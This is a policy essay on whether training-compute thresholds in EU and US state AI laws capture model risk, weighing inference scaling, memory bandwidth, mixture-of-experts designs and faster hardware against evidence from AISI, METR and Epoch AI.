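Memory bandwidth is also a fixed property of a chip that a laboratory can check before the chip is exported. A model has no bandwidth of its own. Llama 3 70B's speed depends on the chips that run it, and its developer does not control which chips people use because it released the parameters publicly. The memory a model needs depends more on the model itself, but users can change that too. Storing Llama 3 70B's parameters in 4 bits each instead of 16 shrinks them from 140 GB to 35 GB.

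Export controls and model thresholds also have different purposes. Export controls limit how much computing power a country or company can obtain, and each additional chip adds to that total. A model threshold has to identify which models need evaluation, before anyone knows how many copies will run or on what hardware.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 briefly extended US export controls to the parameters of unreleased models trained with 10^26 operations or more. This threshold was based on training compute and did not include memory. The government never enforced the rule, and the November 2026 regulation formally repealed it.

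## How much capability extra inference compute buys

Users can scale up inference by letting a model reason for longer, having it make many attempts and keeping one, or running it as an agent. None of these methods changes the training-compute total. If they could raise any model to any level of capability, training-compute thresholds would be nearly worthless, so it matters where the gains stop.

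### Three ways to spend more computation

A model does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for each token it writes, however hard the question is. A problem that takes twenty steps to solve is therefore difficult to answer in a single token. If the model writes out its reasoning, each step becomes input for the next, and the model can correct earlier mistakes. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) calls this sequential scaling.

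Parallel scaling means making many separate attempts. If a model solves a problem in a share *p* of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is:

*1 − (1 − p)^k*

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, and a 99% chance in 500. Most tests contain problems that vary widely in difficulty. Ten attempts are often enough for a problem the model solves one time in ten, but one it solves one time in a hundred needs about a hundred attempts. Each tenfold increase in attempts therefore tends to solve a similar number of additional problems, until only those the model never solves are left.

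AlphaCode, a programming model from 2022, solved almost no problems with one attempt per problem, over 15% with 1,000 attempts and over 30% with a million. METR (2026), a group that tests AI agents, quotes the research behind these figures in a review of capability measures.

Generating many attempts is of little use if the user can't tell which one is right. A programmer can run each candidate program against a set of tests, and a mathematician can put each proof through a proof checker. Where no such check exists, the user must rely on a vote among the answers or on a second model that scores them. If a model gives the right answer in 20% of its attempts and the same wrong answer in 30%, collecting more votes only makes the wrong answer more certain to win. METR also quotes *Large Language Monkeys*, a 2024 paper by Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, in which the share of problems with at least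 one correct attempt kept rising as the number of attempts grew by a factor of 10,000. The results from voting and scoring models stopped improving after several hundred attempts.

Game-playing programs used this division of labour earlier. In DeepMind's AlphaGo, one network proposed moves and another scored the resulting positions. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues note that this let AlphaGo examine far fewer positions than the chess computer Deep Blue, which searched more than a hundred million per second.

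Agents get feedback from outside the model. An agent that writes a program, runs it and reads the error message learns something it might not have worked out by thinking longer. It can keep making progress for hundreds of steps if each result helps it choose what to try next. The extra steps are wasted if it has already made a fatal mistake or gets no useful feedback.

### The exchange rate of 2023

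Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI estimated in 2023 how far extra inference compute could make up for less training compute. Their figures predate models trained specifically to reason at length, but people still use them in arguments about thresholds.

| Kind of task | Increase in inference compute | Reduction in training compute for the same performance |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 10 to 100 times | About 10 times |
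| Tasks with step-by-step reasoning or separable parts | 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times |
| Tasks with cheap checking and many attempts | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

Villalobos and Atkinson saw the last rate only in programming and formal mathematics, and they had little confidence in it because they extrapolated well beyond their data. On an easier mathematics test, extra attempts eventually stopped helping.

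The rate at which inference compute can replace training compute also changes with a system's skill. For the board game Hex, Villalobos and Atkinson varied how many positions a program examined before each move. A weak program needed about 40 times as much search to make up for a tenfold cut in training. Close to perfect play, about 13 times as much search made up for a 40-fold cut, and at perfect play no further tradeoff was possible.

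How much AlphaCode gained from extra inference compute depended heavily on whether its programs could be checked. When it could submit only ten programs per problem, it had to select them without confirming which were correct. Under that limit, about 28 times as much inference compute substituted for ten times as much training compute, and generating more programs beyond that brought no further gain.

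Developers can also make the opposite trade by training a smaller model on more data. Epoch AI's formula implies that a model with a fifth of the parameters can perform equally well if it is trained with about 16 times as much compute. This may be worthwhile for a company with many users, since each answer costs less. Two equally capable models could therefore fall on either side of the EU threshold, with training totals of 3 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the one above the threshold would need less memory.

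### What happens when only the budget changes

The best recent evidence comes from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The study gave six Anthropic and OpenAI models far more inference compute than evaluators normally allow. The models ranged from Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. Each model had ten runs at every task and could submit more than one answer per run. In half the runs, the model was told whether each answer was correct. When the context passed 130,000 tokens, the software replaced earlier steps with a summary.

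The table's last column gives the average gain per tenfold increase in the budget, because some budgets grew much more than others.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
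| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues describe the gain on TerminalBench as modest, but the budget rose by only 37%, and all six models were still improving at the limit. The raw gains therefore understate the contrast between TerminalBench and HealthBench. The FrontierMath result is uncertain because it covers only 12 problems and the gains varied widely among the models.

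Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam. Resubmitting answers raised the success rate by 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when it was not. Even the lower figure overstates the models' ability, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct. Counting only the first or last answer, as a real user might have to, lowered the scores on most of the tests.

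The same problem affects the comparison between long and short runs. Splitting a fixed budget into ten runs raised the average success rate from 50% to 78% on HealthBench and from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam. These figures assume that someone can pick out the successful run, which is harder for medical advice than for a computer program. On the other three tests, splitting the budget added only three to six points. Three of the newest models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one. Claude Opus 4.8 likewise did better in *EdgeBench* with one 12-hour run than with six two-hour attempts.

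### Larger budgets for cyberattacks

Hacking gives an agent plenty of feedback, because an attempt to break into a system usually works or fails visibly. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, found that each doubling of the token limit added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Agents solved about 8% of the tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Runs under the higher limit cost about $10 on average and at most $60.

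McFadyen and colleagues report results for ten models on 71 tasks in which the agent has to break into a system and find hidden text. Every model was still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped making progress at a low level, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview levelled off near the top.

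AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. It also estimates models' time horizons, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. Raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the leading models' horizon from about two hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, since the longest task in AISI's set takes a person 12 hours.

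METR (2026) found much less improvement on software tasks. Raising Claude Opus 4.5's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed its time horizon, which would have more than doubled at the rate AISI found for hacking. METR calls the measurement preliminary, and it covers a single model from November 2025. But it agrees with the small gains on SWE-Bench Pro. It also fits the argument that METR researcher Cunningham (2026) makes in *Expenditure on Agents*, that an agent can usually either do a task more cheaply than a person or not do it at all.

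METR's data also contain an exception. RE-Bench gives agents machine-learning research problems and lets them see their scores as they work. An agent's score typically levels off within a single attempt. But *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, a METR staff blog post by joelbkr, reports that results continued to improve as agents made more attempts and kept the best one. This surprised the staff, who had expected the gains to level off.

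Some of these gains may come from giving models enough tokens to finish longer tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that a model may use more computation because it is doing a larger job, even if its cost relative to a person's has not risen. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs for hacking and software tasks rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, even when counting only the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task. A low token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. An agent that fails The Last Ones with 10 million tokens and completes it with 40 million may simply have needed the extra tokens to finish, and has not become as clever as a larger model.

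If a model needs a large inference budget only to finish long tasks, it already had the ability, and an evaluation with a small budget missed it. A regulator could correct that by testing with larger budgets. Extra inference takes a model past a threshold's intended level of capability only if it lets the model do what would otherwise take more training.

### How memory changes the price

Most studies of inference scaling measure its cost in tokens or FLOP. Neither captures the time a chip spends rereading the KV cache, which grows as the model reasons. Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Kinetics*, add this to the cost:

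*total cost = operations + memory traffic × ridge point*

Multiplying the data a chip reads by its ridge point gives the number of operations the chip could have performed in the same time. The formula leaves out parameter reads, which add little per user in a large batch.

Small models lose much of their advantage under this formula. Qwen3-32B has about 53 times as many parameters as Qwen3-0.6B, but at 32,000 tokens its cache is only 2.3 times as large (8 GB compared with 3.5 GB). The small model therefore does much less arithmetic per token but saves little memory traffic.

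Cache reading also grows faster than the number of tokens in a chain of reasoning. A model that writes twice as many tokens rereads a cache that is, on average, twice as long, so total cache reading quadruples. One chain of 50,000 tokens involves about ten times as much cache reading as ten separate attempts of 5,000 tokens each. Memory limits are therefore a reason to prefer parallel attempts to one long chain, provided someone can check them.

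Sadhukhan and colleagues compare a 14-billion-parameter model that generates 8,000 tokens with a 4-billion-parameter model. If only arithmetic counts, the smaller model can generate 24,000 tokens with the same resources, enough to complete most of the tasks they considered. If memory traffic also counts, it can generate only about 9,000.

The tests ran Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on competition mathematics and programming problems, with resource use calculated for an Nvidia B200. Below about 14 billion parameters, moving to a larger model was usually a better use of resources than longer reasoning or more attempts. Only the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models benefited from reasoning for more than 10,000 tokens. Choosing models this way reduced the resources needed to reach a given accuracy by up to a factor of three. The turning point was 7 billion parameters for another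 family of models, so the 14-billion figure does not apply to all models.

Changing the attention design can reverse much of this. With sparse attention, which reads only part of the cache for each token, the smaller models became competitive again. A practical version matched the accuracy of ordinary attention with 8.6 times fewer resources. DeepSeek's models compress the cache and read it selectively, which should also reduce the resources a small model needs to reason at length.

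The calculations also assume a service with many simultaneous users. Sadhukhan and colleagues accept that a smaller model may be better on a personal computer.

Agents can also use memory to reduce computation. McFadyen and colleagues equate 250 steps of SWE-Bench Pro with about 16 million tokens. That is 64,000 tokens per step, far more than a model normally writes in one, so most of them are probably history that the agent sends back to the model each time. Reusing the stored KV cache avoids most of the computation needed to process that history again, which may partly explain why a hacking run with a limit of 50 million tokens costs only $10 on average.

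### Can a model below a threshold match one above it?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suggests in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could perform like one trained with 10^27 if it used 10,000 times as much inference compute. His estimate uses a rule of thumb that increasing inference compute tenfold improves performance as much as multiplying training compute by 10^0.7, or about 5. Four tenfold increases in inference are then equivalent to multiplying training compute by 10^2.8, which takes the model from 10^24 to 10^26.8 FLOP, or roughly 10^27.

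Ord acknowledges that many methods reach a plateau before then, but argues that developers are rapidly raising that plateau. His example is OpenAI's o3, which used 10,000 times as much compute per task as the company's smallest reasoning model, o1-mini. But o3 is a different model with its own training, so the comparison doesn't show that any single model could make use of a 10,000-fold increase. Ord is more cautious in the later *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), which estimates that a tenfold increase in inference compute is worth a 3- to 10-fold increase in training compute and adds that the gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude.

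*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) tested the claim with published results. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the best models trained with around 10^25 FLOP scored 70% with 111,300 tokens. The best models trained with around 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens for the same score. The post gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but 14 times as many tokens is closer to 1.2.

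This is the most direct evidence that extra inference can make up for a tenfold gap in training compute, which is also the gap between the EU and US thresholds. The increase in inference compute may be smaller than the increase in tokens, because models with less training compute tend to have fewer parameters. If the lower-compute models were about a third of the size of the others, they would need only four or five times as much arithmetic, though the saving in memory traffic would be smaller.

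An important weakness of the comparison is that it uses models released at different times, and newer ones have better data and training methods. Some models in the lower group may have done well partly because their developers had trained them to reason, and not only because they used extra tokens. Ruiloba Portilla wrote the post while on a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has proposed an international agreement based on compute thresholds, but the post warns that thresholds should allow for gains from inference.

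In the same data, performance levelled off after some number of tokens for models from every period, and models with more training compute scored higher at any given inference budget. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b allow a cleaner comparison because they came out on the same day. The larger model used nine times as much training compute and scored higher on every test at every reasoning setting, so more reasoning did not let the smaller model catch up.

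On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token as the smaller one. On tau2-bench, which tests agents that use tools while talking to customers, the smaller model gained more. Ruiloba Portilla suggests that extra inference helps small models most on easier tasks. If so, this is somewhat reassuring about training-compute thresholds, since the most dangerous tasks are likely to be hard and long.

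| Task | Evidence that inference can replace training | Multiple of inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions | Models at about 10^24 FLOP matched a score reached at 10^25 | About 14 times the tokens |
| Programming with automatic tests | AlphaCode's results, partly extrapolated | Up to a million times, for 1,000 to 10,000 times less training |
| Hacking | The same models do much better with larger budgets, but no study compares known training totals | Unknown |
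| Medical conversations | Longer runs hardly helped | None found |

Hacking is the most worrying gap in this evidence. The models in AISI's tests are among the most capable available, and their developers have not published their training compute, so we can't tell from the results whether extra inference would let a model below 10^25 FLOP catch up with one above it. If it would, criminals could easily supply the compute. Someone trying to break into one network needs to succeed only once, and could use a thousand times the normal amount of inference on that task. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, processing 100 million tokens would take 2 × 10^19 FLOP, or two millionths of the EU threshold.

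Whether a model can use such a budget depends heavily on its training. AISI gave each generation of models the same software and budgets, and newer models gained more from additional tokens. On FrontierMath, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 levelled off early, while most later models kept improving. McFadyen and colleagues attribute the difference between generations mainly to newer models solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably, and less to their using fewer tokens. Better training can also remove the need for a large budget. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 completed nearly all of the longest tasks in AISI's set of shorter hacking exercises with only 2.5 million tokens.

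Newer models didn't necessarily gain this ability from more training compute. When OpenAI announced o1 in 2024, it published a chart showing that the model's mathematics score rose with both more reinforcement learning and more inference. Reinforcement learning can take relatively little compute, and for DeepSeek's R1 it took about a fifth of the total. It can also take a very large amount, and Ord notes that xAI used around 10^26 FLOP on it for Grok 4 without a clear improvement in performance. A developer could therefore train a model of 8 × 10^24 FLOP to reason well and still keep it below the EU threshold, though the model would probably stop improving at a lower level than a larger one with the same training in reasoning.

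## What memory limits change: capability, speed, cost or number of copies

The argument that training-compute thresholds overlook something important about memory has four premises and a conclusion:

- The harm a model can cause depends on what it can do once people are running it.
- What it can do then depends on its inference resources, meaning the computation, memory and time available for each task.
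- Memory limits those resources.
- Training compute does not reveal them.
- The threshold therefore misses part of the risk.

Ellis-Mohr and colleagues argue something similar about inference compute in general, warning that policymakers who leave it out "risk underestimating a model's real-world impact".

The word "resources" is too broad here because it covers both computation and memory. What a model can do depends mainly on the total computation spent on a task, while memory mainly limits how fast that computation happens. A slow machine can do the same work given more time. Memory therefore limits what a model can achieve only when the user has a deadline or a tight budget, or when the model doesn't fit in the machine's memory.

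### Harm depends on what a deployed model can do

Two copies of the same model can do very different amounts of harm, depending on who runs them and how well the victims defend themselves. Ord writes that thresholds aim to regulate "dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects". A rule that considered how people run a model would have to regulate uses. Ansari distinguishes four parties who could cause harm: the developer, the company that serves the model, the user, and anyone who fine-tunes the model or builds tools around it.

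The premise still holds despite this objection, because a model needs the relevant ability before anyone can misuse it. But a model has no single level of ability, since the same weights achieve more with a larger budget or better tools. A regulator who wants to judge the model itself could ask what it would do under the best conditions a determined user could arrange. Memory limits would then matter only if such a user couldn't get around them.

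### What it can do depends on inference resources

Larger token budgets clearly help with hacking and mathematics but hardly with medical conversations. The extra computation may only bring out abilities that training has already supplied, in which case a well-funded test before release would find them. But someone has to run that test, and the training-compute threshold determines which developers must.

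A model can run faster without doing more computation. In August 2026, OpenAI began a limited preview of its GPT-5.6 Sol model on processors from Cerebras, which keep the weights in fast on-chip memory. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) gives a speed of up to 750 tokens a second, or 14 times the standard rate, which implies about 54 tokens a second on the usual hardware. According to Cerebras (2026), the weights, precision, context and reasoning settings are the same on both. The training compute is therefore the same too.

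The answers should therefore be equally good, though rounding differences may change an occasional word. Anthropic also sells faster output from several of its models, and in its *Fast mode* documentation it promises up to 2.5 times the speed with "no change to intelligence or capabilities".

Cerebras found that, on samples matched for quality, the fast version of GPT-5.6 Sol finished professional tasks 5.6 times faster and questions from Humanity's Last Exam 6.9 times faster. Cerebras sells the hardware, but the figures are plausible. They are lower than the 14-fold increase in writing speed because an agent also spends time waiting for tools. If only the writing sped up, a 5.6-fold overall gain would mean that writing took about 88% of the original time.

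When time is short, running a model faster can make it more capable. In *EdgeBench*, Claude Opus 4.8 did better with one 12-hour run than with six two-hour attempts. A machine six times as fast could fit most of the longer run into two hours, unless too much of that time went to waiting for tools.

### Memory limits those resources

Long reasoning puts a particular strain on memory. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) describes how reasoning lengthens the context, which enlarges the KV cache until it becomes the largest cost of running the model. Sadhukhan and colleagues estimate that beyond 4,096 tokens of reasoning, attention uses 10 to 1,000 times as many resources as the arithmetic on the parameters, counting both operations and memory traffic.

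An operator can usually relax the memory limit by renting more chips or chips with faster memory. Software can relax it too. Sadhukhan and colleagues used a simple form of sparse attention to make their models up to 26 times faster on Nvidia H200s. On this view, memory is just one of several things that affect the price of inference.

A model can run without enough fast memory if the operator keeps its parameters in the computer's ordinary memory and sends them to the chip as needed. For Nvidia's B200, *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* puts the bandwidth of that link at about 64 GB per second, 1/125 of the chip's own memory bandwidth. Fetching Llama 3 70B's 140 GB of parameters would take 2.2 seconds per token, so a 100,000-token chain of reasoning would take two and a half days instead of half an hour. That would be too slow for a commercial service, but a criminal willing to wait might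 accept it.

Spending more helps less when each step depends on the one before. At 48 tokens a second, the limit for Llama 3 70B on two H100s, a 100,000-token chain takes about 35 minutes. Rereading the growing KV cache would add about two minutes, even with the cache stored at 8 bits per number so that it fits in memory. A thousand copies could produce a thousand such chains in the same time, but they could not split one chain between them and finish it in two seconds.

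Giving one copy more hardware speeds it up, but only to a point. Four H100s have twice the bandwidth of two, which would at best cut the wait to 17 minutes. According to Cerebras, the chips have to synchronise after every layer, and each added chip slows this step, so adding hardware eventually makes the model slower. The premise is therefore strongest for long serial tasks with a deadline, and weak for work that an operator can divide among many copies.

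### Training compute does not reveal them

The mixture-of-experts model DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Imagine a dense model with 37 billion parameters, trained on the same text. The parameter-based formula gives the same total for both:

*6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP*

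Chip time supports this figure. The report gives 2.664 million H800-hours for pre-training, which comes to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the chips ran at about 35% of their peak 16-bit speed.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Imagined dense model |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Memory for parameters at 8 bits each | 671 GB | 37 GB |
| H100s needed to hold the parameters | 9 | 1 |
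| Parameters read per token for one user | About 37 GB | 37 GB |

DeepSeek-V3 needs 18 times as much memory to hold its parameters as a dense model with the same number of active parameters per token, but it reads no more parameters per token when it serves a single user.

The extra capacity probably makes the model more capable. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compared a dense model of 4.1 billion parameters with a mixture-of-experts model of 26.7 billion. Both used 3.8 billion parameters per token and learned from the same 262 billion tokens in the same order, so each took about 6 × 10^21 FLOP to train. The mixture-of-experts model scored 57.4 on the academic test MMLU and 58.4 in school mathematics, compared with 48.6 and 35.5 for the dense model.

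A developer can also save training compute by storing more parameters. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion were active. It slightly outperformed a dense model of 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model needed nearly three times as much storage but only about a seventh of the training compute. If that compute ratio held for much larger models, a mixture-of-experts model trained with 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP could match a dense model trained at the EU threshold.

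This is the best evidence that a training-compute total leaves out something about memory that matters for capability. But its practical importance is limited, because nearly all leading models now use mixtures of experts, so a regulator comparing two of them will rarely be comparing a sparse model with a dense one. The two may still differ in how many parameters they store for each one they use.

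Adding storage also has diminishing returns. Cheng and colleagues tested models that look up short phrases in a large table of stored numbers. Enlarging the table from 5.7 to 18.5 billion parameters raised the MMLU score only from 60.4 to 60.6 and lowered the scores on two of the four programming tests. They suggest that the larger model needed more training. They also found that replacing too many experts with the table hurt performance, since "memory cannot replace computation".

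The tables don't have to be stored in expensive HBM. When Cheng and colleagues put a 100-billion-parameter table in ordinary computer memory, the model's output per second fell by less than 3%. A law that measured only HBM would not have counted any of those parameters.

A defender of thresholds could accept all of this and reply that a threshold has to work before release, when nobody knows which chips people will use, and that later evaluation can cover what it leaves out. Ord notes that the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out how providers can meet their duties, requires developers of the most advanced models to account for inference compute. This is a good answer for models above the threshold, but it doesn't help with a model like DeepSeek-V3, whose training compute is about a third of the EU threshold, unless the Commission designates it.

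### More inference for each task means fewer copies

A developer that has just trained a model can use the same chips to run many copies of it. If each task needs 100 times as much inference, those chips can handle only 1% as many tasks at once. Ord adds that we could instead picture the same number of copies working 100 times more slowly. Either way, the AI does 1% as much work per day.

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimates that OpenAI's inference chips could support about 7 million "digital workers" on tasks that AI can already do. The estimate compares the number of tokens that AI processes in a day with the number a person gets through by reading, thinking and writing. If each task took 100 times as much inference, the same chips would support about 70,000 digital workers.

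Ord counts only computation, but memory can make the loss larger. Cache reading grows with the square of a chain's length, so a chain 100 times as long requires 10,000 times as much cache reading, while 100 separate attempts require only about 100 times as much. If cache reading is the bottleneck, the same chips would complete only 0.01% as many tasks with the longer chains. Sparse attention would bring the figure closer to 1%.

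Ord estimates that each tenfold increase in inference compute makes a system up to ten times as expensive to use, so the first AI systems to match people at a job might cost more than the people do. If so, researchers and governments would have some time to study these systems before companies adopted them widely.

It is disputed whether capability gains have required developers to run fewer copies. Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, sees moderate evidence that as agents complete longer tasks, hourly costs are rising exponentially among the most capable models. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting…*, finds that the length of tasks AI can complete has still doubled about every three months when spending on each task is capped at 1/32 of what a person would cost. If the reply is right, most recent progress has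 not required running fewer copies.

Expensive inference also makes a model's weights less valuable to steal. The thief avoids the cost of training but still has to pay for chips to run the model, and at commercial scale the chips would be most of the total cost. For the same reason, Ord expects open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, to become somewhat less useful and less dangerous if their performance depends on a lot of inference.

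The exception is someone who needs only a few successes, such as Ord's example of a person seeking information that would help them acquire chemical or biological weapons. That person can use far more inference on one question than a company could afford for every customer, so more models, whether stolen or open, become good enough.

### Harms that need speed and harms that need one success

The table applies these distinctions to several kinds of harm. The entries are judgements, not measurements.

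| Harm | What the model must provide | Effect of slow memory |
|---|---|---|
| Help with a chemical or biological weapon | One success, usually with no deadline | Adds time and a modest cost |
| A break-in at a chosen target | One success before the target fixes the weakness | Small, unless defenders act quickly |
| Fraud by live phone call | Quick replies, and many copies for a large operation | Prevents long reasoning before each reply |
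| Mass-produced scams or propaganda | Many cheap copies | Raises the cost per message |
| Automated AI research | Many copies and fast serial work | Slows the research |

An attacker who wanted Llama 3 70B to write 100 million tokens while trying to break into one network would need 24 days on two H100s at 48 tokens a second. At $2 per chip-hour, the price that the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* assumes for an H800, this would cost about $2,300. Ten attempts of 10 million tokens each could share a batch and finish in two and a half days for about $230 in total, if each attempt kept only a few thousand tokens in its context. Llama 3 70B would probably fail either way, because of its limited ability and not because of slow memory.

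Live fraud has stricter time limits because the victim is waiting for a reply. People speak at roughly three or four tokens a second, so a model generating 48 tokens a second is fast enough for an ordinary reply. If it wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning first, the victim would wait 21 seconds, compared with 1.3 seconds at 750 tokens a second. OpenAI's list of legitimate uses for its fast mode includes live customer support and analysing system failures and financial transactions as they happen.

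Memory could matter most for automated AI research, which benefits from both speed and the number of copies. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run about a million superintelligent copies at 500 words a second, using 6% of its computing resources. GPT-5.6 Sol already writes about 560 words a second on Cerebras hardware, assuming about three-quarters of a word per token, but it is much less capable than the forecast systems and OpenAI offers this speed to few customers.

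More copies would not fully make up for slower ones. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* summarises a July 2026 report arguing that limits on parallel work could delay an explosive acceleration of progress even with millions of automated researchers. Speed already affects research at OpenAI, where staff commonly run a batch of experiments overnight and study the results in the morning. With the fast mode, they are beginning to complete several rounds in a working day.

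Memory limits therefore offer little protection against catastrophic misuse by a patient individual, so for that risk it matters little if a threshold ignores them. Ignoring them matters more for harms that depend on how much work AI can do in a week.

### A brake that better hardware can release

A memory limit slows a trained model. A threshold that ignores this may place duties on the developer of a model that few people can afford to run. For a safety rule, covering too many models is better than covering too few. Exempting a model because it needs a lot of memory would be a mistake, since those with the most resources could still run it.

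Better hardware can make a model run faster after training has finished. GPT-5.6 Sol became up to 14 times faster without any change to its weights. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* reports that Cerebras ran Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, at 981 tokens a second, nearly seven times as fast as cloud services that use ordinary AI chips. Two of Nvidia's announced Rubin chips would raise the limit for Llama 3 70B from 48 to 314 tokens a second, cutting the 35-minute chain of reasoning to about five minutes.

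None of this adds to a model's training compute, so a model below the threshold stays below it. In the EU, providers of models above the threshold already have to assess systemic risks and could take faster hardware into account. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, but the provider doesn't have to report that the model now runs ten times as fast. In the three US states, no one can bring a model below the threshold under the law.

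Faster hardware adds capability only when time is limited, because someone who can wait could get the same result from a slower machine. In a fixed amount of time, a machine that is ten times as fast can run ten times as much inference. By Ord's rule of thumb, that improves performance about as much as using five times the training compute, so a model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP could perform like one at the EU threshold. This is probably an overestimate, because the gains from inference level off and the agent's tools may not get any faster.

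The price of speed can fall quickly too. When Anthropic launched its fast mode with Claude Opus 4.6, it charged $150 per million output tokens, six times the standard rate, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. Anthropic charges $40 for fast mode on the newer Opus 5.5, so a 100,000-token chain of reasoning costs $4 instead of $15.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) makes a broader version of this point in reply to Ord. It estimates very roughly that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls five- to tenfold each year, so a task that costs $50,000 today might cost $500 in two years. Estimates vary widely, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study in which the annual fall was about 3-fold for one mathematics test and 24-fold for another.

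Much of this fall comes from new models rather than faster hardware. In Epoch AI's example, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025 to solve 27% of the FrontierMath problems, while GPT-5.2 needed 5 million in December. A new model has its own training-compute total, which a regulator can check against the threshold. If the developer cut the model's running cost by distilling it from a larger one, that total may be well below the threshold.

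## Powerful models below the thresholds, and what explains them

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Some of these outdid every earlier model in at least some respects. None of the models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP is a frontier model under the definition that California, New York and Illinois share.

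Anthropic's disclosure is stronger evidence than any earlier count because Anthropic knows its own training compute, which outsiders have to estimate. But McCandlish gave no figures for individual models, so it is unclear which ones were below 10^26 FLOP and by how much. Anthropic also wants a lower threshold, and the disclosure helps its case. The European Commission could check part of the disclosure, since providers must notify it of every model above 10^25 FLOP.

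### Which models each threshold misses

Outside estimates are consistent with McCandlish's statement. CSIS found three models above 10^26 FLOP in Epoch AI's data, and none of them was a Claude model. This is weak evidence on its own, because Epoch AI can include a model only if it has enough information to estimate the model's total training compute.

All three of those models came out in 2025, so a Claude model that advanced the frontier in 2026 must have outperformed them in some respects with less training compute. Training compute is still informative about models of the same age and type, such as OpenAI's two gpt-oss models.

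Which models a threshold misses depends on where it is:

| Model | Training compute | Above the EU's 10^25? | Above the states' 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | About 4 × 10^24 FLOP | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes | No |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | Less than 10^26 FLOP | Not disclosed | No |
| Grok 4 (2025) | More than 10^26 FLOP | Yes | Yes |

The figure for R1 is the total for its base model, DeepSeek-V3, plus the later training that taught it to reason.

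McCandlish's statement is therefore evidence against a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but it is almost no evidence for or against the EU's threshold of 10^25. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP is below the state threshold but has nine times the compute of the EU's. R1 is a better example of what the EU threshold misses. It was among the strongest reasoning models when it came out, though it is now far behind the leading ones.

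In California, a company can be a frontier developer because of one large model while its other models remain outside the law. It has to publish a transparency report only when it releases a frontier model. Its duty to report incidents covers those "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models", according to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute. Singer, Bateman and colleagues write in the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) that the law is supposed to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy. If it leaves out some of the most capable models, the state has to rely on what their developers choose to publish.

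The legislature foresaw part of this problem. It found, according to AGORA's copy of the law, that models from smaller companies, or models "behind the frontier", may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need new legislation. It did not mention models that are at the frontier but below the compute threshold.

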